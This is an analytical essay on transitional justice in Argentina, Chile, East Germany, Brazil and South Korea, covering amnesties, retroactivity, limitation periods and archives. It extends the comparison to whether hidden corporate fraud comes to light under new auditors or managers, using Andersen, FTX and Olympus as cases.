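New verdicts do not always mean more people are punished. In November 2026, after a two-year trial, a court in Mar del Plata handed down 15 life sentences for crimes against 119 victims. All 15 men had already received life sentences in other trials, according to APFDigital's *Mar del Plata* (2026). The verdict added nothing to their punishment, but it gave the victims a finding on their own cases. The court found ten of the men responsible for rape or sexual abuse of women in captivity.

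Some obstacles could return. Witnesses have been at risk even under democracy. Jorge Julio López, a survivor who had testified against a former police chief, vanished in September 2006 and has never been found. *Trials into crimes against humanity press on amid political tensions* (Grainger, 2026) describes slow courts, ageing suspects and criticism from the government of Javier Milei, and reports that human rights organisations have sued to save a unit that searches the military archives. If a hostile government closes the archives and lets the courts run slowly, most of the remaining suspects will die untried, even without another amnesty.

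### Chile: a negotiated exit

Augusto Pinochet's government passed its amnesty in April 1978, twelve years before it left office. The amnesty covered crimes committed from the coup of September 1973 to March 1978, the period of most of the killings. Under pressure from the United States, the government excluded from it the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former minister whom Chilean agents had killed with a car bomb in Washington.

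Pinochet lost a plebiscite in 1988 and accepted the result, but the handover followed the dictatorship's constitution. Appointed senators denied the new government the votes to repeal the amnesty, and Pinochet remained army commander until March 1998. He had warned that the rule of law would end if anyone touched his men. In December 1990 the army confined its troops to barracks on alert, and in May 1993 soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace. Both episodes happened during inquiries into army payments to Pinochet's son.

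Chile in 1990 therefore still faced all the obstacles that Argentina had overcome by 1985, except the obstacle to exposing the crimes. President Patricio Aylwin appointed a truth commission, which reported on more than 2,000 killings and disappearances but did not name those responsible. The Letelier case was the main exception to the lack of punishment. In 1995 the Supreme Court confirmed prison sentences for Manuel Contreras, who had run the secret police, and his deputy. They could be tried because a foreign government had insisted that the amnesty exclude the case.

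Some of the change in Chile came before Pinochet's arrest in London in October 1998. A reform had enlarged the Supreme Court and brought in new judges. In January the judge Juan Guzmán accepted a criminal complaint against Pinochet, and in March Pinochet gave up command of the army. In September the Supreme Court reopened a disappearance case that lower courts had closed under the amnesty. The arrest added to the pressure for a trial at home and probably sped up the process.

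Pinochet returned to Chile in March 2000. Within months the courts stripped him of his immunity as a senator, and Guzmán charged him over a series of killings in 1973. In 2001 an appeals court suspended the case because he had dementia. More charges followed, but he died in December 2006 without a conviction.

The courts went further with his subordinates. Judges reasoned that a kidnapping continues until the victim is found, alive or dead, so a disappearance from 1974 was still going on when the period covered by the amnesty ended. In 2004 the Supreme Court used this reasoning to uphold the sentences of Contreras and other secret police officers, although Congress had not repealed the amnesty.

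24 Horas' *Más de 10.900 años de cárcel* (2026) analyses a prison service list of 339 people convicted of such crimes. Their sentences add up to 10,954 years, and 269 of the people belonged to the army or had links to it. Six in ten have a recorded sentence start date of 2021 or later, more than 30 years after Pinochet left the presidency. The list dates from 2025 and probably leaves out people who had died or served their time, which would tilt it towards recent cases.

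Chile has 339 convicts and more than 3,200 dead and disappeared, or about one convict for every ten victims. Argentina has 1,245 convicts and 8,960 missing people in the truth commission's report, or about one for every seven. The comparison is rough because the two lists don't measure quite the same thing, and Argentina's ratio is much lower if the true toll was closer to the 30,000 that human rights groups cite. But the gap is smaller than the difference between the two transitions would suggest. Negotiation protected Chile's officers for a long time, and Pinochet until he died, but it did not protect most of them for life.

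Punishment in Chile is now under some pressure. José Antonio Kast, a defender of Pinochet, became president in March 2026, and his justice minister, Fernando Rabat, was once Pinochet's lawyer. In October an AFP report in El Financiero, *Gobierno de Kast rebajó penas a presos por violaciones de derechos humanos*, said that the ministry had shortened the sentences of two people convicted of dictatorship-era abuses and at least 56 convicted of sexual offences. According to 24 Horas' *Rebaja de penas a violadores de DDHH* (2026), one of the two was a former secret police agent, who got 19 months off, and the ministry had dropped the criterion that earlier governments applied. Rabat replied that the law required the reductions, which prisoners can earn by good behaviour after serving half their sentence.

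The practice began before this government. *Rabat y Larraín rebajaron condenas a 22 represores de la dictadura* (Del Valle, 2026) describes an investigation in which the outlet Reportea counted 22 such reductions, some of them under an earlier president, Sebastián Piñera. After the October reports, the ministry suspended new reductions. The opposition brought an impeachment motion against Rabat and, according to El Ciudadano's *Constitutional Accusation Against Justice Minister Rabat Extends to President Kast* (2026), demanded to know whether Kast had given the instructions. The ministry has also proposed to stop the national human rights institute from filing criminal complaints, and it plans to cut the 2027 budget for finding the disappeared. These two measures could do more lasting harm than the shorter sentences, because they would reduce the number of future cases.

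### Why successors hold back: the old guard's power

The usual explanation for the difference between Argentina and Chile is the balance of power between old and new elites. In 1991, Samuel Huntington advised new democratic leaders not to prosecute if the old rulers had started or negotiated the transition. If the old regime had collapsed, they could try its leaders, but should do so within a year and leave the lower ranks alone. Huntington had already seen Argentina pursue the lower ranks. The Argentine revolts helped to inspire the theory, so they are not an independent test of it.

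Skaar (1999), in *Truth commissions, trials—or nothing?*, predicts that the outgoing regime will want no action but grudgingly accept a truth commission, while the public will want trials but also settle for a commission. Skaar expects the new government to put its own survival first and so respond to whichever side can hurt it more.

| | Old regime strong | Old regime weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Public demand strong** | Truth commission | Trials |
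| **Public demand weak** | Nothing | Unresolved, probably nothing |

Chile in 1990 belongs in the top left box and got a truth commission. Argentina in 1983 belongs in the top right and got both trials and a commission. Skaar also expects policy to change as democracy becomes established and a coup becomes riskier, so a country that did nothing at first may hold trials later, which fits Chile well.

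Argentina is a harder case for Skaar's classification, which treats a regime that has lost a war as defeated, and so as no initial threat to its successor. In 1987, less than five years after surrendering in the Falklands, the Argentine army could force a law through Congress. Its motive to resist had grown more than its strength. The defendants in 1985 were nine retired commanders, but by 1987 they were several hundred serving officers with troops. This suggests that resistance depends on how many people a prosecutor threatens as well as on how strong they are.

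The theory has two other weaknesses. Skaar judged the strength of public demand from the accounts of other scholars who knew which countries had held trials, which makes it easier to find a good fit. The theory also mainly concerns what governments choose, but judges and private lawyers made many of the decisive moves in both countries after 1995.

For a company, the comparison would depend on how much power the departing leaders keep. A founder who steps down as chief executive but keeps a controlling block of votes is closer to Pinochet in 1990 than to Argentina's junta in 1983, although the successor fears dismissal rather than a coup.

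### Why successors hold back: their own secrets

Some new governments keep the secret police files closed even when the old rulers are too weak to retaliate, so the balance of power cannot explain their choice. *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010), the political scientist Monika Nalepa's study of Poland, Hungary and the Czech lands after communism, suggests another reason. The secret police had recruited informers inside the opposition, and opposition leaders did not know how many, so opening the files might ruin their own side.

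Lustration means screening people for secret collaboration and exposing those who collaborated or barring them from office. Nalepa and Remington stress that it differs from a purge of known officials. Everybody already knows who the ministers and generals were, so dismissing them reveals nothing, whereas lustration can reveal that one's own colleagues were collaborators.

The model is meant to explain why the communists would have believed the opposition's promise to leave them alone. They could have clung to power but handed it over in return for that promise. Once the opposition was in government, nothing seemed to stop it from breaking its word.

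Suppose opening the files would end the careers of 20 politicians from the old ruling party. It would also expose either 5 or 30 informers in the opposition, and the opposition's leaders don't know which. They count each ruined rival as a gain of one and each ruined colleague as a loss of one.

- With 5 informers, opening the files brings a net gain of 15.
- With 30 informers, it brings a net loss of 10.
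- If both numbers are equally likely, the average result is a gain of 2.5, so the leaders would open the files.

The old rulers know how many informers there were, because their police ran them. They can risk giving up power if the number is 30, since the opposition would hurt itself more than them by breaking its promise, but they have more reason to hold on if it is 5. Their willingness to negotiate therefore suggests that the number is high. Once the opposition thinks the chance of 30 informers is above 60%, it expects to lose by opening the files, so it keeps its promise out of self-interest. The rulers may be bluffing, but the opposition can't find out without opening the files.

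The protection lasts only while the people in government have something to hide. Elections bring in new parties, some founded by people who were too young or too obscure for the secret police to recruit. Such parties can use the files against both the former communists and the former opposition. Poland's communists negotiated their exit in 1989. In June 1992 the interior minister circulated lists of alleged collaborators that included President Lech Wałęsa, and parliament dismissed the government the same night. Poland did not pass a lustration law until 1997. Czechoslovakia, where the regime had collapsed within weeks of mass protests, passed one in 1991.

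These dates fit Nalepa's account, but they also fit the balance-of-power theory, since the Polish communists had kept more influence than the Czechoslovak communists. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how many informers each opposition had and how many its leaders thought it had. The files are an imperfect record of the actual number and contain nothing about what the leaders thought.

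Argentina's case hints that the logic applies beyond secret informers. Luder, the candidate who said the junta's amnesty could not be undone, had been acting president in October 1975, before the coup. In that role he had signed decrees that extended the army's campaign against the guerrillas to the whole country. A full inquiry into the origins of the repression could have embarrassed his party, while Alfonsín had no such history.

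Nalepa's model also applies to companies more easily than the fear of a coup does. A chief executive promoted from within may have approved the decision that full disclosure would reveal, and directors who kept their seats may have been told about it at the time. If so, an outsider should be more willing than an insider to open the company's files, and whether the new leaders were involved should matter more than whether all the old leaders were replaced.

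## Can acts that were permitted, pardoned or long past still be punished?

A new government that wants trials and has the power to hold them can still lose in court. The defendants can argue that the act was lawful when they did it, that an amnesty has since covered it, or that too many years have passed. In the Argentine and Chilean cases, the main dispute was over amnesties. East Germany's leaders argued that they had obeyed their own state's law, and their trials are probably the best-documented test of that defence.

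### The rule against retroactive punishment

Most legal systems bar courts from punishing an act that was not a crime at the time, or from imposing a heavier penalty than the law then allowed. This rule is in Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and governments may not suspend it even in wartime. The rule lets people know in advance what they could go to prison for. It also prevents a government from making past acts criminal in order to punish its enemies, a particular danger just after a change of regime.

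The rule binds judges as well as legislators. A judge may not extend an offence to cover similar conduct, but may clarify what a law means, as long as people could reasonably have foreseen the result. Much of the dispute over the East German trials was about whether the judges had interpreted East German law or replaced it.

### What the border law allowed

About two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961. The East German government then built the Berlin Wall and later lined the border with mines and automatic guns. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights cited an official toll of 264 deaths at the border and one working group's count of 938. Nobody knows the exact number because East German officials kept the incidents secret.

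The defendants relied on section 27 of the State Borders Act of 1982, which had replaced a similar police law of 1968. Section 27 allowed guards to shoot to prevent a "serious crime" or to arrest someone strongly suspected of one. Leaving the country without permission was a crime, and most people below retirement age could not get permission. The offence became serious if, for example, the person endangered someone's life, used dangerous methods or crossed with others. The defendants argued that a guard who shot a fugitive was preventing a serious crime.

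But section 27 also called the use of firearms the most extreme measure and required guards to give a warning in most cases, preserve life where possible and give first aid. Their actual orders were to arrest "border violators" or "annihilate" them, and to protect the border at all costs. If someone got across, a military prosecutor investigated the guards on duty. In December 1984 two guards shot Michael-Horst Schmidt, aged 20, in the back as he climbed the Wall on a ladder. He did not reach a hospital for two hours and bled to death. The guards were congratulated, and the only regret expressed was about how much ammunition they had used.

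### How the German courts rejected the defence

The treaty that unified Germany in 1990 required courts to judge acts committed in East Germany by East German criminal law, unless West German law was more lenient. East German law already punished murder with ten years to life in prison, so prosecutors could rely on an existing offence, but they needed a reason to disregard the permission to shoot.

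They found one in the work of Gustav Radbruch, a German law professor who wrote about Nazi legislation after the war. Under Radbruch's formula, an unjust statute normally remains valid, because people need to be able to rely on the law even when it is bad, but it must give way to justice once the conflict between the two becomes intolerable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the highest criminal court, acknowledged that the formula doesn't specify what counts as intolerable and used human rights treaties as a more precise test. In 1974, East Germany had ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights, which protects the right to life and the freedom to leave one's own country.

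In the case of the defence officials Fritz Streletz and Heinz Kessler, three German courts reached the same result by different reasoning.

- The Berlin Regional Court held in 1993 that the practice of killing fugitives violated basic justice so flagrantly that nobody could use it as a defence.
- The Federal Court of Justice added in 1994 that a correct reading of the border law, even at the time, would not have excused the killings.
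- The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1996 that the ban on retroactivity is normally absolute, because citizens are entitled to trust laws passed by a democratic parliament that respects basic rights. It found no such basis for trust where a state had outlawed killing on paper while encouraging it at the border.

The second argument requires reading a dictatorship's statute in a way that the dictatorship's own courts never did, although it sounds the least troubling because it implies that the law never changed. The Constitutional Court more candidly admitted that it was making an exception to the rule, and it tried to keep the exception narrow.

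### Could the defendants have foreseen a trial?

Streletz, Kessler and Egon Krenz, East Germany's last communist party leader, challenged their convictions at the European Court of Human Rights. Their strongest objection was that they could not have foreseen being convicted. No East German prosecutor had ever charged them over the shootings, and no East German court had read the border law as the judges who convicted them did. If a later court can reject the reading that everyone in authority followed at the time, knowing how the law is applied gives people little protection.

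The Court unanimously rejected the objection in March 2001. It pointed out that East Germany's constitution and border law protected life, and that since 1968 its criminal code had barred anyone who violated human rights from citing a statute or an order as an excuse. The defendants had sat on the bodies behind the secret orders and had largely created the gap between these laws and the practice, so they could not claim that the practice had misled them. The Court also noted that the freely elected East German parliament of 1990 had asked for prosecutions, so a democratic East Germany would probably have tried the same people without reunification. This is a fairly good reply to the charge of victors' justice.

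The Court's statement that none of the escapes counted as a serious crime under the East German code is weakly supported. The code listed crossing jointly with others as a serious crime, and two of the victims, Lutz Schmidt in 1987 and Chris Gueffroy in 1989, had each gone with a friend. The Court did not explain why these attempts fell outside the definition. The result would probably have been the same, since guards had to preserve life where possible even when stopping a serious crime, but the text of the law favoured the prosecution less clearly than the Court suggested.

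The reply about who created the practice also doesn't work for an ordinary soldier. On the same day, in *K.-H. W. v. Germany*, the Court upheld the conviction of a former guard who had shot a man swimming towards West Berlin in 1972. It reasoned that even a private could not blindly obey orders that flagrantly violated his own country's legal principles. Three of the 17 judges dissented. One dissenter stressed, in an opinion reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, that the guard, unlike the leaders, bore no responsibility for the contradiction between law and practice. The dissenter seems right, because a guard of 20 had to see through a system the leaders had built and risked an investigation if he let someone escape.

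The reasoning about the leaders would also fit executives who publish a safety policy and privately tell staff to ignore it, since they too would have created the gap between written rules and practice. But the German courts had a murder statute to apply, while breaking one's own published policy is not in itself a crime.

### Few of those investigated went to prison

German prosecutors investigated roughly 100,000 people for all kinds of East German state wrongdoing, including rigged elections, political trials and the border killings. They charged about 1,700 and obtained about 750 convictions. Fewer than 50 people received unsuspended prison sentences.

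Berlin prosecutors charged 246 people over the border killings, and courts convicted 132 of them: 80 guards, 42 senior military figures and 10 political leaders. The leaders generally received heavier sentences. Streletz got five and a half years, Krenz six and a half and Kessler seven and a half. Streletz and Kessler left prison after about two thirds of their terms. The guard who killed Gueffroy initially received three and a half years, but his final sentence was two years, suspended. Erich Honecker, who had led the country for 18 years, never received a verdict because he was dying of cancer.

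The low totals partly reflect the rule against retroactivity. Radbruch's formula applies only to extreme injustice, so the courts still treated much of what the regime had done to its citizens as lawful. Weak evidence and the defendants' age also kept the totals low. A change of regime does not necessarily bring mass imprisonment, since Germany imprisoned very few people despite a complete break with the old regime, a functioning judiciary and plenty of money.

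### Crimes with no time limit

A limitation period protects defendants from charges that they can no longer answer because witnesses have died or forgotten. The protection is harder to justify if the defendants caused the delay by controlling the police and the courts. Legislators and judges have found three main ways around limitation periods.

The first is to exempt the gravest crimes from any time limit. A 1968 UN convention does this for war crimes and crimes against humanity. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder or torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. France's highest criminal court applied the same principle to Klaus Barbie, the wartime Gestapo chief in Lyon, whom a jury convicted in 1987. Bulgarian prosecutors could charge communist-era officials only under ordinary murder laws, and the country's Supreme Court ruled that the time limit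 had expired.

The exemption can conflict with the rule against retroactivity. According to *The Difference Law Makes*, a 2011 Uruguayan law let courts treat the dictatorship's atrocities as crimes against humanity, a category new to the country's criminal law. Uruguay's Supreme Court struck the law down in 2013 because the legislature had passed it long after the acts. Argentina's Supreme Court had accepted similar prosecutions.

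The answer depends on whether international law already made these acts criminal when they took place. If it did, the Uruguayan legislature only wrote down an existing crime. In a separate opinion in the *Streletz* case, Judge Loucaides argued that the Berlin Wall killings were already crimes under international law, because states had accepted crimes against humanity as part of that law by the time of the shootings. A judge who thinks that only a national statute can properly warn people that an act is criminal will side with Uruguay's court.

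### Crimes that have not ended

The law treats a continuing crime as still going on, so the limitation period has not begun. Chilean judges used this reasoning for unsolved kidnappings, and Brazil's Supreme Court is now considering whether it applies to hiding bodies.

The Brazilian case concerns the Araguaia guerrillas, communist fighters whom the army wiped out in the Amazon region in the early 1970s. According to PUC-Rio's *Amicus Curiae ARE 1.501.674 PA* (2026), a submission to the court, prosecutors accuse the army officer Lício Maciel of killing three militants in an ambush in 1973 and hiding their remains. They accused a second officer, Sebastião Curió, of helping to hide the bodies between 1974 and 1976.

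Brazil's amnesty covers political and related crimes committed between 2 September 1961 and 15 August 1979. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2010 by seven votes to two (MercoPress, *Brazilian Supreme Court Upholds Former Military Regime 1979 Amnesty Law*, 2010). The majority held that only the legislature could revise it. Later that year the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Brazil could not use the amnesty to block investigations of grave abuses.

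Justice Flávio Dino proposed a way to allow some trials without overturning the 2010 decision. In *Recurso Extraordinário com Agravo 1.501.674 Pará*, he reasons, much as the Chilean judges did, that anyone who kept a body hidden after the amnesty's final date was still committing the crime. He adds that an amnesty can forgive only past acts, since otherwise it would give people a kind of credit for future crimes.

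Brazilian courts already treat hiding a body as a continuing crime in ordinary cases. Dino cites a 2007 decision which held that an offender who hid a body while under 18 could be tried as an adult if the body was found after the offender turned 18.

The Supreme Court had not settled the question by mid-July 2026, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Amnesty or Accountability?* (2026). Dino voted in February, but Justice Alexandre de Moraes then asked for more time, which suspended the judgment.

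Even if Dino's view prevails, it will permit only limited punishment, because the killings would remain under the amnesty and hiding a corpse carries a maximum of three years in prison. The same article of the criminal code punishes destroying a body, but that crime ends once the body is destroyed. Under his reasoning, an officer who burned his victims' bodies in 1974 would, oddly, be safer from prosecution than one who buried them. Three other appeals before the court raise the broader question of whether the amnesty can cover grave abuses at all.

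Sampaio, Villas Bôas and colleagues (2026), in *The Federal Supreme Court's Last Chance*, report that federal prosecutors brought 53 criminal cases against 72 agents of Brazil's dictatorship between 2012 and 2022. None led to a final conviction. Trial courts convicted in two cases, but higher courts overturned both, and judges dismissed at least 32 cases directly because of the amnesty. Of 139 agents identified as involved in the abuses, at least 96 have died without a judgment on the substance of their case. The federal prosecution service (MPF) reports in *Nota Técnica 2/2026* (2026) that 18 cases have ended permanently because of the amnesty, limitation periods or the deaths of the accused.

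### Stopping the clock

The third method is to leave out of the limitation period the years in which the offenders could not realistically have been prosecuted. South Korea did this in 1995. General Chun Doo-hwan had seized control of the army in December 1979, and troops killed large numbers of protesters in the city of Gwangju in May 1980. Chun was president until 1988, and his fellow plotter Roh Tae-woo then was president until February 1993.

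Insurrection had a limitation period of 15 years, so the time for charges over the 1979 mutiny appeared to run out in December 1994. In July 1995 prosecutors declined to charge Chun over the seizure of power, reasoning that the courts had no power over a successful coup. Public anger grew, especially after the discovery of Roh's secret political funds that autumn. In December the National Assembly passed a special law under which the 15 years had not started until Roh left office in February 1993, so they would end in 2008.

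The law's critics argued, with good reason, that reviving an expired limitation period differs from extending one that is still running, because once the period ends the suspect has a settled right not to face charges. In February 1996, five of the nine judges on South Korea's Constitutional Court thought the law unconstitutional for any offence whose period had already run out, but striking down a law required six votes, so it survived. A court sentenced Chun to death that August. An appeal court reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, and Chun left prison under a pardon in December 1997, after about two years in custody.

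Germany passed a similar law in 1993 for crimes that East Germany had left unpunished for political reasons, so that the limitation period did not run until reunification. The United States is stricter, and its Supreme Court ruled in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that legislators may not revive a criminal charge once the limitation period has expired. A country that wants to suspend the period therefore has a stronger legal position if it acts before the period expires, although the offenders may still be in power then. Limitation periods for company offences raise a similar timing problem.

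### Do laws already on the books help?

All these methods are attempts to make up for a law that was missing or inadequate at the time. Prosecutors should have an easier task if their country already had an atrocity law, meaning a national criminal law against genocide or crimes against humanity. *The Difference Law Makes* tests this by comparing countries that had such a law before their transition to democracy with countries that did not.

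| | No earlier atrocity law | Earlier atrocity law |
|---|---|---|
| New prosecutions per country per year | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Verdicts per country per year | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The study's estimates for crimes committed before the transition amount to about one new prosecution every two years in countries with an earlier law, compared with one every five or six years elsewhere. Trials also came sooner in countries with such laws. Half held their first within about three years of the transition, and three quarters within six.

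Countries inclined to hold trials may also be inclined to pass atrocity laws, so the study counts only laws that predate the transition. Repressive governments had adopted many of these laws as part of a general modernisation of their criminal codes. The study also groups countries that were similar in ways that predict whether they adopt such laws, such as their level of democracy and the number of international organisations active there, and gives more weight to comparisons within those groups. It then controls for other factors, including past repression, wealth and amnesties.

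Laws passed after the transition had no statistically significant link with trials. This fits the idea that earlier laws help because they avoid the retroactivity problem, but it does not prove that later laws have no effect.

The result about the number of trials is stronger than the one about speed. The speed result has a p-value of 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the laws had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about 8% of the time. The study can't rule out an unmeasured difference between the two groups of countries, such as a stronger legal profession. It also lacked the data to test whether the laws help to overcome limitation periods and immunities. And it counts trials whether or not prosecutors used the atrocity law. East Germany had such a law from 1968, but the border killers were convicted of ordinary homicide.

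Guatemala is the study's main example of a law that prosecutors did use. In 1973, a military-dominated government included crimes against humanity in a new criminal code, apparently as a technical matter. Four decades later, prosecutors used the code against the former dictator Efraín Ríos Montt, whose army massacred Maya villagers during his rule in 1982 and 1983. Because the code predated the massacres, the charges did not require a retroactive law, and Guatemala's 1996 amnesty did not cover genocide or crimes against humanity.

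Ríos Montt's trial began only in 2013, 27 years after Guatemala returned to civilian government. The court sentenced him to 80 years, but the Constitutional Court annulled the verdict within days, and he died in 2018 during a retrial. An existing law removed one obstacle, but powerful people in Guatemala still opposed the trial.

### How the Stasi files survived

Prosecutors need evidence, and the East German security service, the Stasi, began destroying its files in November 1989. On 4 December, residents of Erfurt who had noticed smoke from the local Stasi building went in and stopped the burning. People in other cities did the same over the following days, and a crowd entered the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. They saved most of what later became an archive with about 111 kilometres of records, along with some 16,000 sacks of torn paper. The foreign intelligence branch was allowed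 to dissolve itself and destroyed nearly all its files.

During the negotiations over reunification, West German officials wanted to place the Stasi files under tight restrictions in the federal archives. Activists occupied part of the Stasi headquarters again in September 1990 and went on hunger strike. A 1991 law then opened the files to the people the Stasi had spied on and gave prosecutors access.

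The Stasi had helped to cover up deaths at the border, so its papers could show what had happened and who was involved. The cases against the leaders also depended on party and army records. To convict Krenz, the Berlin Regional Court traced the orders from meetings of the Politburo and the National Defence Council through the military to the guards who fired. Argentine prosecutors had relied on survivors because the suspects had burned many of the files, but the people killed at the Wall could not testify.

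From 1961, a West German office in Salzgitter also collected reports of killings and other abuses in East Germany, mostly from refugees and released prisoners. By reunification it had registered more than 40,000 incidents. Its staff could not question guards while the regime lasted, but their records gave prosecutors a list of cases to start from when the regime fell.

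## Does hidden misconduct come out when a company gets new managers or owners?

East Germans had to occupy the Stasi's offices to save its files, but a company's records pass to whoever runs it next, so new managers or owners can read them from their first day. It is harder to find out whether they read them and whether they tell anyone what they find, because misconduct that stays hidden isn't counted.

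### How much corporate fraud stays hidden?

The best measurement comes from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five big accounting firms in the United States. In 2001 it audited about a fifth of the country's large listed companies, including the energy company Enron, whose false accounts came to light that autumn. The scandal destroyed Andersen, so all its clients had to find new auditors. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies' accounts for similar fraud.

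*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large US companies. It counts misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. If the two groups were equally honest beforehand, any extra misconduct found among the Andersen clients would normally have stayed hidden.

One of the study's measures is restatements, where a company corrects accounts it has already published. Excluding clerical errors, the study's figures imply about 51 restatements among the former Andersen clients, or 14.4%, and 117 among the other companies, or 4.9%. If the extra scrutiny uncovered everything at the Andersen clients, then 14.4% is the true rate in both groups, and ordinary scrutiny catches 4.9 out of every 14.4 cases, or 34%. The study repeats the calculation for three other measures,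 one based on enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Share that ordinary scrutiny detects |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud class actions of all kinds | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two rows most, because new auditors are well placed to find false accounts but less likely to discover, say, price-fixing. Pooling those two rows gives a best estimate that 33% of corporate fraud is detected (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), so about two thirds goes undetected.

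The study then estimates how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33, the detection rate for accounting problems, gives about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. This step is open to question because the 3.4% covers securities fraud of every kind. The study's detection rate for that broader category, 47%, would give about 7%.

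The assumption that all fraud at the former Andersen clients came out is surely false. About a quarter of them kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm and brought the account along. Any fraud that stayed hidden at the former clients would put the true detection rate below 33%, so this error would make the study understate how much fraud goes undetected. The assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies matters more, because if they were unusually dishonest, the study would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000, they looked no worse. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, there was again no statistically significant difference between the groups.

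Two other weaknesses are harder to answer. Only about seven of the 21 frauds exposed by auditors were at former Andersen clients. If there had been five, the detection rate in that row would be 41% instead of 29%. The frauds are also only alleged, because the companies settled out of court and nobody proved that the managers meant to deceive.

Andersen's collapse replaced these companies' auditors, but not their managers or owners. The study is therefore evidence that misconduct can come out under the old management if outsiders have access to the accounts and a strong reason to look. It also helped that the collapse was unexpected, which left Andersen's clients little time to hide evidence. Argentina's officers, by contrast, knew for months that they would be leaving power and burned their files.

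In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied the reported fraud cases at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. They found that detection depended more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on investors, the SEC or auditors. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could expect a financial reward.

### Do new chief executives disclose more?

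Most research on new chief executives measures the losses they report, which is only indirect evidence about hidden misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenges of Succeeding a Long-Tenured CEO* (2023) describes a study of companies whose previous chief executive had served for more than seven years. In the first few years after the change, these companies reported significantly larger write-offs and restructuring costs, and sold off more of their businesses. A write-off acknowledges that an asset is worth less than the accounts had stated, so new management seems to reveal some bad news.

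But new chief executives can also gain from exaggerating the bad news. *Big baths around turnovers* (2023) explains the "big bath", in which a new chief executive takes as many losses as possible in the first year, blames them on the predecessor, and then looks better when profits recover. Those hired from outside seem to do this more than those promoted from within. A large write-off after a change at the top may therefore mean that the old management hid losses, that the new management is inventing them, or both.

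The evidence on restatements is also discouraging. *Can Management Turnover Restore the Financial Statement Credibility of Restating Firms?* finds that companies that replaced their chief executive or finance chief after a restatement were more likely to restate again. The study attributes the later restatements mainly to the new managers themselves, rather than to their cleaning up old accounts.

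Exposure of misconduct can also cause a change of management, rather than result from one. *CEO turnover around earnings restatements and fraud* finds that, among companies that restated their earnings between 1996 and 1999, chief executives were more likely to leave if the restatement was severe. Companies that changed chief executive were also more likely to face SEC enforcement later. The successors may have helped investigators, but it is at least as plausible that boards removed the executives whose misconduct was most serious.

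None of this shows whether a new chief executive is more likely than an incumbent to reveal hidden misconduct. Individual cases can show how misconduct comes out but not how often, because researchers have no case to study when an owner finds misconduct and keeps it hidden.

### FTX: a successor who works for the creditors

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded in 2019. It secretly passed billions of dollars of its customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also controlled. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that a leaked balance sheet showed much of Alameda's wealth was in a digital token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them all. On 11 November it filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried handed over control to John Ray, an insolvency specialist who had managed what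 was left of Enron.

The first exposure therefore came nine days before the change of management, through a leak and a run on the exchange. Within a week of taking over, Ray told the bankruptcy court that FTX had no trustworthy accounts, that supervisors had approved payments by posting emojis in a chat, and that Bankman-Fried had often used messaging apps set to delete messages automatically. Ray's team also helped the investigation by securing the surviving records and giving evidence to prosecutors.

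A legal rule made this easier. A company can normally keep its lawyers' advice confidential, but that right belongs to the company, not to the executives who asked for the advice. The US Supreme Court held in 1985 that new managers who take control of a company can waive this confidentiality, so former executives can no longer rely on it for protection.

Three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, less than a year after the bankruptcy, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The defence had complained that FTX's new management was working so closely with the government that it was effectively part of the prosecution.

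Ray had few reasons to protect the old management, because his job was to recover money for creditors and finding out who took it would help. But the creditors could not assume the new managers were independent, because the law firm that ran the bankruptcy had also advised FTX before the collapse. In January 2024 a federal appeals court ordered the appointment of an independent examiner, whose report largely cleared the law firm.

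The FTX case moved quickly because the company ran out of money. A company that hides a dangerous practice but stays solvent will not get a bankruptcy manager, however serious the danger. FTX's customers also learned something was wrong when they could not withdraw their deposits, but many kinds of unsafe conduct produce no such obvious sign.

### Olympus: a chief executive without control

Olympus, a Japanese maker of cameras and medical equipment, lost heavily on financial investments after Japan's asset bubble burst in 1990. Its executives moved the losses into funds outside the company's accounts. Years later they covered the losses by having Olympus overpay for acquisitions. When it bought the British company Gyrus in 2008, for example, it ended up paying about $687 million to advisers, roughly a third of the purchase price. Advisers on such a deal normally get 1 or 2%.

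The concealment continued through several changes of leadership. An independent panel later concluded that three successive presidents had known about the losses. Nalepa's model of implicated successors would predict this, because presidents who gave an honest account would have implicated themselves.

Michael Woodford, who became president in April 2011, had not been involved. He had worked for the Olympus group for 30 years, but mostly in Britain, far from the finance staff in Tokyo. That summer the Japanese magazine *Facta* published allegations about the acquisitions, and Woodford began to question Tsuyoshi Kikukawa, the previous president, who had stayed on as chairman. Woodford then commissioned an outside accountants' report on the Gyrus fees and asked Kikukawa to resign.

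On 14 October the board dismissed Woodford, who had also been chief executive for two weeks. The company blamed a clash of management styles. Woodford gave the documents to the *Financial Times* and contacted Britain's Serious Fraud Office. Kikukawa resigned on 26 October, and on 8 November Olympus admitted that it had hidden losses for years. By then its shares had lost more than two thirds of their value.

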